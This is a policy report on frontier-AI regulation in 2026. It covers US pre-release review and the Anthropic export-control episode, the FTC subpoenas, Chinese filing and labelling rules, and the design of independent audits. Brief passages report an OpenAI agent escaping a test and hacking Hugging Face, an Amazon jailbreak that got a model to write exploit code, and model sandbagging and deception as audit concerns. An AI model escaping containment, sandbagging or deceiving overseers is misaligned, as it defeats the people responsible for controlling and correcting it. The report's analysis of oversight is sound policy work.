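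These definitions would miss most of the cases that have worried people. OpenAI lost control of a model in July 2026, when its agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, but nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the escape to California only if the model had also deceived the company in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight victims, far fewer than 50, and no developer had lost control of a model. A federal draft from June 2026 had a broader definition that did not require actual harm, though it left out deception, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

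The public can't tell how many incidents companies have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. A low total could mean that serious incidents are rare, that the definition is narrow or that companies are not reporting. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

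### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order that threatened lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft published in June, could have overridden the frontier laws in California and New York, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override made it worse than nothing. In July the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident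 reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

The present burden of following state rules is light. A developer can write one framework for both California and New York and meet both states' ordinary incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Supporters of an override say that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules, which is a fair worry about the future.

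### Thirty days of access before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the hacking abilities of advanced models, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires several agencies to create a classified set of tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the security of military networks, then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

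Developers of covered models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). One clause states that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

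Officials finished the detailed framework about two months later. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The exemption spares small open projects a security review. But an open-weight model can't be withdrawn once it is released, so testing it beforehand would be especially valuable if it had dangerous abilities.

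### How two Anthropic models left the market

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went beyond requests and restricted access to an Anthropic model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

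The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. It reports that less capable models, including competitors', could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration.

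The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and said, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. This contradicts Anthropic's account, in which the government withdrew a product over abilities that anyone could get elsewhere. If the administration's account is right, the government stopped the public from using one of the most powerful hacking tools in existence.

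Anthropic proposes a common scale for such disputes. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on added ability.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

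The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. One of the legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners everywhere. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

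### Does this amount to licensing?

The June order disclaims a licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it can sell, and a White House official denied approving releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. But on June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned to open the model to everyone. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

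Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step creates a licensing regime, but the steps together amount to one because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic. He repeated the argument in October on the legal site Lawfare. Conner's think tank opposes Trump on most things, but some people on the right agree with Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says its writer predicted that the order would lead to involuntary licensing when Trump signed it. Industry executives also told *The Wall Street Journal* that skipping the review would be risky.

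"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description for closed models with the strongest hacking abilities, but it doesn't fit the rest of the market, which includes the photo app and most of the products in this account. An ordinary licensing system would also protect companies with published criteria, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and an appeal, none of which this one provides. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the arrangement the "worst version" of licensing for that reason.

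Just Security, a law and policy site, expected the courts to stop any permit scheme not authorized by statute. Courts can do so only if someone sues and the restriction lasts long enough for a judge to rule. A developer that will soon need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to cooperate instead, as Anthropic did.

Politicians could misuse this power. Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May that a government able to delay a developer's revenue could demand changes to its models' output. Some people suspected revenge because Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department since February over the military's use of its models.

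The evidence for revenge is weak. Amazon's researchers had found a real jailbreak, and the government also held back OpenAI and lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis. But without published criteria, nobody can show that officials treated Anthropic as they would have treated a friendlier company. That uncertainty is harmful even if every official acted honestly, because other developers may try to please the administration as a precaution.

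### What officials can examine and what they keep secret

Much of the technical work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre and the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original order harder to explain.

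Anthropic has since promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with computing power and technical staff. The company also promised to tell officials about significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Those reports are based partly on monitoring how customers use Claude, so the arrangement could give the government some information about that use.

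The public knows much less about the rules. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government replied on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme.

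There is a good case for keeping the hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published tests and attackers could learn from them what officials fear most. Hiding the procedure is much harder to justify. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials have already discussed the framework with executives from the leading companies but largely left out open-source developers. A new company therefore can't read the rules its largest competitors are following.

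The secrecy also affects other governments. In his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer that gives the EU's AI Office access could come into conflict with the US government, but it could be fined in Europe if it refuses.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

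The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can demand a company's documents without a new AI law. The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

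In September 2025 the FTC used a separate power to study companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, monitored that harm after release and made money from user engagement. The FTC can use this power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry is more adversarial. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said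 the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

Officials can use a subpoena to uncover what a safety report leaves out. The ban on deception also makes companies' voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a developer tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger and it doesn't, the FTC can act even though no law required the test. On its own, the ban would encourage companies to promise as little as possible. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish a framework that officials can compare with internal documents.

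The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. People may also suspect that the FTC is being misused for political ends, because Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025. A personal feud is a less likely explanation for its investigations, since they cover both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the public can't see how it chose its targets.

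### Three bills and the idea of resident evaluators

The administration still prefers agreements to legislation. On December 3, its AI task force and company leaders set an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors under a nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies had told the Senate that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

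*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsor has dropped the provision in the July version that would have done so.

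| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The government must approve the model | The model must meet government standards |

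The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI after the July hack. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

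The draft's resident evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. This is an advantage over the June order, which gives the government at most 30 days at the end of a process that may have lasted months. Evaluators working in the building could also ask staff about a strange result the day it appeared. They might not have prevented the July escapes, which happened during tests, unless their job included checking the test environment.

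An evaluator who shares an office with a company's staff may come to see problems as they do, or hope for a job at the company. The government could reduce these risks by rotating evaluators between companies and limiting where they can work afterwards. Private testers have a different conflict of interest if developers choose and pay them, as has happened with auditors under the Digital Services Act.

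The number of evaluators needed is manageable. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), discussing a different proposal, counts roughly five frontier developers. Ten evaluators at each would make about 50 people, somewhat more than the EU has in its AI safety unit. Finding people with the right skills would be harder, because the companies they would inspect can pay them far more. The institute suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch, but warns that the strength of a government testing requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases.

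All three bills are far from becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has Republican support, from a single backer.

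Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into force, so if Trump signed it in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. Several generations of models could appear before then, since in 2026 OpenAI went from previewing GPT-5.6 to launching GPT-6 Astra in less than three months. However, a new regulator does need time to hire people and write standards, and rushed tests might lead it to block safe models or approve dangerous ones.

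The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, more than a year before most of the standards applied. During that time, the Secretary could stop a release without settled criteria. The Commerce Department did much the same in June, but without clear legal authority. Conner wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review whenever the government restricts a model, and those protections would matter most before the standards took effect.

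## China: registration before launch and platforms that check for AI labels

The American government reviews a few powerful models before release, under rules it keeps secret. China makes far more companies go through a government check before they offer generative AI to the public, and it publishes the safety standard for that check. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办), announced in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that 1,245 services had completed the national procedure by October 31. Another 955 apps and features had registered with local offices.

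### Who has to file

China requires two filings, one for algorithms and one for generative AI, from services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities". In practice, these categories cover most chatbots and image generators open to the public, because people could use them to form or spread opinions.

The algorithm filing requirement began in 2022 with recommender systems, and a 2023 regulation extended it to software that generates or alters media. A company must describe its algorithm to the CAC and submit its own assessment of it within ten working days of launching a service. Officials learn what the product does, but the filing doesn't delay the launch.

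The generative AI filing comes before launch. A developer applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. According to Digital Policy Alert, an application builder that uses a filed model through an API only has to register locally. The two-person photo app would take this shorter route. It would also have to display the model's name and filing number, so the woman in the photograph could find out whose model the app used if she knew which app had made the picture.

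The register grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in the state newspaper *China Daily*. In February 2026 it held 796, with 481 local registrations. That month, officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The CAC can take down a service that hasn't filed, and is more likely to do so if the service has many users or produces illegal content. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, adds that companion chatbots need a separate security assessment once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users. The founder of Alien Chat, a companion service, has faced criminal prosecution over pornographic text that its AI wrote.

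### What the safety standard tests

The standard took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for fields such as medicine. It also describes three tests of a model's answers.

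| Test | Smallest question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers safe? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Does the model refuse what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still meet the 90% pass mark, but the test applies to the model's raw output, before the company's filters have removed anything.

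The third test stops companies from passing by making their models refuse every sensitive question. The questions the model should answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A general-purpose chatbot therefore has to discuss Chinese politics without saying anything the state forbids.

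The difficulty of the tests depends on who writes the questions. The standard sets the number and subjects of the questions, but a company that builds its own question bank could fill it with easy ones. The standard also suggests using banks of risky questions to improve the model during training. If a company reused those questions in its assessment, a high score would mainly show that the model had seen them before.

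Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies knew what was technically possible, but they were also helping to write a standard by which they would be judged. The standard is formally a recommendation, but officials can use it when they review filings. CSET doubts that its stricter parts are enforceable while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so quickly.

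The standard continues to apply after launch. Companies must scan what users type, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and suspend people who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to report illegal use to the authorities. OpenAI's referral threshold concerns violence, but the Chinese duty covers anything illegal, which can include political speech.

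The standard also covers models that run on a user's own device. Services that use these models must check their output against a keyword list, keep safety logs, and be able to upload the logs when the device is online or export them locally. Three services that run on phones completed the filing in September and October 2026. These rules give China some control over AI that runs outside a data centre, but not over someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it without the company's software.

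### Three copies of one image

Since September 1, 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025; archived by AGORA) divide the labeling duties between the service that generates the content and the platform that spreads it.

The generator adds a visible label wherever its output could mislead the public, such as a notice on an image or at the start of a video. It also adds hidden data to the file, identifying the content as AI-made and listing the provider's name or code and a reference number. If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider must tell the user about the user's own duty to label the content, and must keep logs for at least six months. The rules make no such exception for the hidden data.

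Suppose the man with the photograph of his former colleague uploads three copies of the altered picture to a Chinese social network.

The first copy has its hidden data intact. The network reads the data and must add a clear notice that the picture is AI-generated. It also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the file. If the woman complains, the network can identify the company that made the picture, and that company may be able to match the reference number to the man's account.

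The second copy has no hidden data, but the man declares that he used AI, so the network must add a notice that the picture may be AI-generated. This is useful for honest artists, but someone posting a fake nude of a colleague is unlikely to declare that they used AI.

The third copy has neither hidden data nor a declaration, so the network has to look for a visible label or other traces of AI. If it finds any, it marks the picture as suspected AI content. Otherwise the picture goes up without a notice. The system is therefore weakest against people who intend to deceive. A correct label wouldn't help the woman much either, because a fake nude can humiliate her even when everyone knows it is fake.

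Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose a network receives a million pictures with no hidden data and no declaration, and AI made 50,000 of them. A detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would mark 40,000 AI pictures and 19,000 real ones, so almost a third of its "suspected" labels would be wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

The word "suspected" fairly expresses that uncertainty, but platforms can also limit a post's reach or remove it if they decide the user failed to label it. In November 2026 the Beijing news site 京报网 reported that a user had sued a platform for treating original work as unlabelled AI content (*原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了*). The measures forbid harming people through improper labelling but don't set up an appeal process.

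Short videos have faced stricter rules since June 14, 2026. An AI label must appear within the first three seconds and take up at least 5% of the picture's width, according to *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary on a state news site. Uploaders must choose from a set of labels that also covers staged scenes, and platforms must not distribute a video without the proper label. The commentary welcomes this as a move from punishing people afterwards to blocking content in advance, but blocking content in advance also makes people worry about censorship.

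### App stores and enforcement campaigns

The labelling measures require app stores to ask whether a new app offers generative AI and, if it does, to check the developer's documents on labelling. Apple and Google write their own rules for AI apps elsewhere, but the Chinese state prescribes this part of the review.

A developer could submit good documents for an app that doesn't label anything, so the value of the check depends on whether stores also test the apps. Huawei has added a special review of filings and labels to its store, according to a CAC statement in 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also retest samples of apps already in their stores, the CAC said in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Neither statement gives the number of apps that failed.

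The CAC enforces its rules largely through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms search for violations over several months. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports results from the 2025 campaign. In February 2026 the CAC announced penalties for unlabelled AI content (TechNode, 2026). That April it began a four-month campaign whose targets included unregistered models, disinformation and "digital swill", its term for low-grade AI content, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

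| Campaign | AI products, sites or apps | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, April to June 2025 | 3,500 | 960,000 | 3,700 |
| Unlabelled AI content, February 2026 | Not given | 543,000 | 13,421 |
| First phase, from April 2026 | 14,000 | 6 million | 26,000 |
| Second phase, to September 2026 | 2,400 | 5.61 million | 49,000 |

The figures may be larger in 2026 because people broke the rules more often, officials searched more thoroughly for violations or the CAC counted more kinds of them. The figures can't show whether AI content became less deceptive, because the CAC didn't estimate how much it missed.

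In a separate drive on short-video labels, platforms removed 241,000 videos and corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times in roughly two months, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台*. But the CAC's examples were mostly people acting out invented stories, such as a single father delivering food with his child, so these totals are weak evidence about AI.

Large companies have also broken the rules. In April 2026 the CAC found that three ByteDance services, the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, had not labelled AI content effectively. It warned and penalised those responsible but gave no details of the penalties, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026).

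### How often labels survive sharing

Beijing's regulator reported that 68 companies in the city were using both visible and hidden AI labels by September 2026. The companies had labelled 597 billion items when AI generated them and more than 800 million during distribution, according to MLex's *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels* (2026).

The second number is about 0.13% of the first, but that isn't the share of labels that survived, because most of what a chatbot writes is never posted on a social network and one picture can appear there thousands of times. To measure survival, someone would have to follow a known set of labelled files from the generator to the published post.

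Journalists have run small tests of whether platforms outside China label AI-made content. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a standard hidden label to eight large social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month, the publication Indicator reported a larger test of about 500 AI-made posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled roughly 30% of them.

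Both tests measured whether viewers saw a label, which matters more to the public than whether hidden data survived in the file. A platform can keep the data and ignore it, or remove the data after using it to add a label. The tests are more than a year old and did not cover Chinese networks, where the law requires platforms to check for the data. Chinese networks may well do better, but the published totals are not enough to confirm this.

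### Labelling rules in Europe, India and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, or who publishes AI-written text to inform the public, must disclose it, with some exceptions. These duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, but generators already on the market had until December 2 to add the marking. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright compares the EU duties with a draft of China's rules.

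Article 50 doesn't require a social network to check uploads for the marking. The Digital Services Act lists labelling deepfakes as one way for a designated service to reduce its risks, so the Commission could press a large network to do it. But a European network that receives the man's picture with its hidden data intact has no specific duty to read that data. The man wouldn't have to disclose anything under Article 50 either, because it doesn't cover personal use.

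India's approach is closer to China's. Under rules in force since February 20, 2026, AI tools must add a prominent label to what they generate and, where technically feasible, permanent hidden data. Large social networks must ask users whether a post is AI-made, check the answer by technical means, and label the post if it is AI-made. A network that knowingly allows violations can lose its legal protection for what users post. India also cut the deadline for obeying official removal orders to three hours, which helps victims but leaves little time to question a bad order.

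From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect standard hidden data in files and show it to users. This roughly matches the first of China's three checks. The check avoids most false alarms because the platform doesn't have to guess, but it misses any file that lacks the data.

### A public standard with private results

China gives platforms a clearer task than the Digital Services Act does. A company can quickly test whether its software reads a hidden label, while it could spend years arguing over whether its measures were "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. China also sets the method for adding labels in a mandatory national standard, which has almost the force of law, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. This gives different companies' software a common format to read.

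The register also lets Chinese officials identify who made a filed model and find many of the apps that use it if the model turns out to be dangerous. But the register is less complete than it looks. In the first phase of the 2026 campaign, officials dealt with 14,000 AI products, more than six times the 2,200 entries on the two lists in October. Some of those products were individual agents that may not have needed their own entry, but officials were also looking for services that had failed to file.

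A serious political drawback is that the CAC both supervises AI and censors the internet, and its campaigns combine the two jobs. In the second phase in 2026, it targeted fake disaster footage, impersonation and disturbing videos involving children. It also punished people for AI parodies of *Journey to the West* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, two classic novels. The total of 5.61 million items includes all of these categories, so outsiders can't tell how many removals suppressed jokes rather than protected victims.

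Hidden labels could also help officials find critics. Police might use a reference number to trace the man with the photograph, but they could also use one to trace someone who made a cartoon of a politician. A democracy could reduce that danger by requiring a court order before a company links a label to an account. It could also leave individual reference numbers out of the file, but that would make the man harder to trace.

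Other countries can copy the labelling rules without the political censorship, as the European and Californian laws show. The filing test is harder to separate from censorship, because passing depends partly on political obedience. But the test's published standard, with set sample sizes, is an advantage over the secret American framework.

Outsiders can read the Chinese standard but can't see how each service performed. The public register lists services without their test scores, and the CAC's campaign reports don't include the number of posts that platforms labelled wrongly. The regulator could publish both without revealing anyone's conversations. It could also let independent researchers upload a few thousand marked and unmarked files to each large network and count how many it labels correctly.

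## Independent auditors and the access they would need

An independent auditor could examine confidential results, such as the scores from China's filing tests, and publish a judgement of them. The value of that judgement depends on who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor could see.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection and found that they are organised very differently. It concluded that audits were unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account without sustained work on the institutions around auditing. More recent designs for AI audits differ mainly in those institutions.

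### Who hires the auditor and what follows a bad report

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of leading developers. It raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a research institute that plans some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become the industry's auditor.

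*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's proposal for private firms and nonprofits to audit the developers of the most capable closed models, under rules set by public authorities. The auditor would examine the whole company, because an audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. A developer might protect its public chatbot well while running a riskier version internally or storing its model weights carelessly. The developer would probably hire the auditor at first. The developer's board and executives would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted copy. The auditor could not stop a release, so the proposal relies on customers, insurers, investors and regulators to act on a bad report. It does not cover application builders such as the two-person photo company.

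In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring independent audits of large frontier AI developers. From January 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the state. A bad report carries no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for each later one.

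Much of the law requires companies to follow safety frameworks they wrote themselves. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A developer could therefore write a vague framework and pass. The audit would catch a company that published an ambitious framework and ignored it, whereas nobody could reliably catch companies that broke the promises they made to the White House in 2023.

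Under the original version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers immunity from civil claims over harm, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A victim could have lost a lawsuit because a private organisation had approved the model before it caused harm. The law firm Pillsbury called this immunity a "certification shield". Lawmakers first weakened the shield and then removed it.

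The governor signed a much milder version on September 9, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which a state agency must by 2028 publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No company has to use one. The organisations can take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must report every year on their methods and funding but don't have to publish their findings. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, whether it was audited is relevant but doesn't decide the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

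LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6. It probably helped that the law was voluntary. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists several earlier bills that included compulsory audits, among them a draft of SB 53, and notes that California had enacted none of those requirements.

Meta's Oversight Board offers another model. It reviews Meta's decisions about individual posts, and Meta must obey its rulings. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), a founding member of the Board recommends it as a blueprint for AI. Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Only Meta contributes to the trust that funds the Board. The Board's wider recommendations aren't binding, though one of its committees tracks and publishes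 what Meta does about them.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's proposal | The developer, at first | The developer, at first | The whole company | A summary or redacted report | Pressure from customers, insurers and regulators |
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | A redacted report and summary | The state can sue over violations |
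| California's SB 813 | A company that wants an audit | Usually that company | The risks of a model or system | No duty to publish findings | No automatic consequence |
| Oversight Board | The Board recruits its own members | Meta, through a trust | Decisions on posts, and the policies behind them | Rulings and follow-up | Meta must obey the ruling but not wider advice |

A board like Meta's would suit disputes about judgement better than technical ones. It could review a sample of the cases that OpenAI decided not to refer to the police and say whether the threshold was reasonable. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. Relying on appeals would also be a problem, because a user the company had secretly reported to the police wouldn't know to appeal. The founding member wants boards for AI to look for risks without waiting for complaints.

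### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor who uses only the public interface sees what a customer sees. They can ask an image model for a fake nude and record the refusal, but can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. Most outside evaluators still had only this kind of access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Auditors can use logs to find out what happened to real users, and internal documents to find out what the company knew. If a sample of the logs contained fake nudes that the filter had missed, the documents might show that staff had noticed the same fault months earlier.

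An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine its weights and the calculations it makes while answering. They can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which gives a better idea of what someone who stole it could do with it. They can also look for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Staff interviews help an auditor compare written procedures with practice. For example, a release checklist may be fully signed even though the engineer who signed it says there was no time to run the tests.

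AVERI combines these kinds of access into four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Main access | Time | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Hidden systems and any deliberate concealment |
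| 2, moderate | Sample logs, safety documents, records of computing use, staff in several departments | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant staff | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

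The proposal recommends the first level for leading developers in general and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced ones. It says the top two levels aren't yet practical. The fourth level borrows from arms control and might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI. At that level, inspectors would destroy samples of computer hardware to look for tampering.

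At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says about itself. An auditor might finish a careful three-week test without learning that the company was also running a more dangerous model. At the second level, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and check that the model being tested was the one customers used.

### How many conversations an auditor would need

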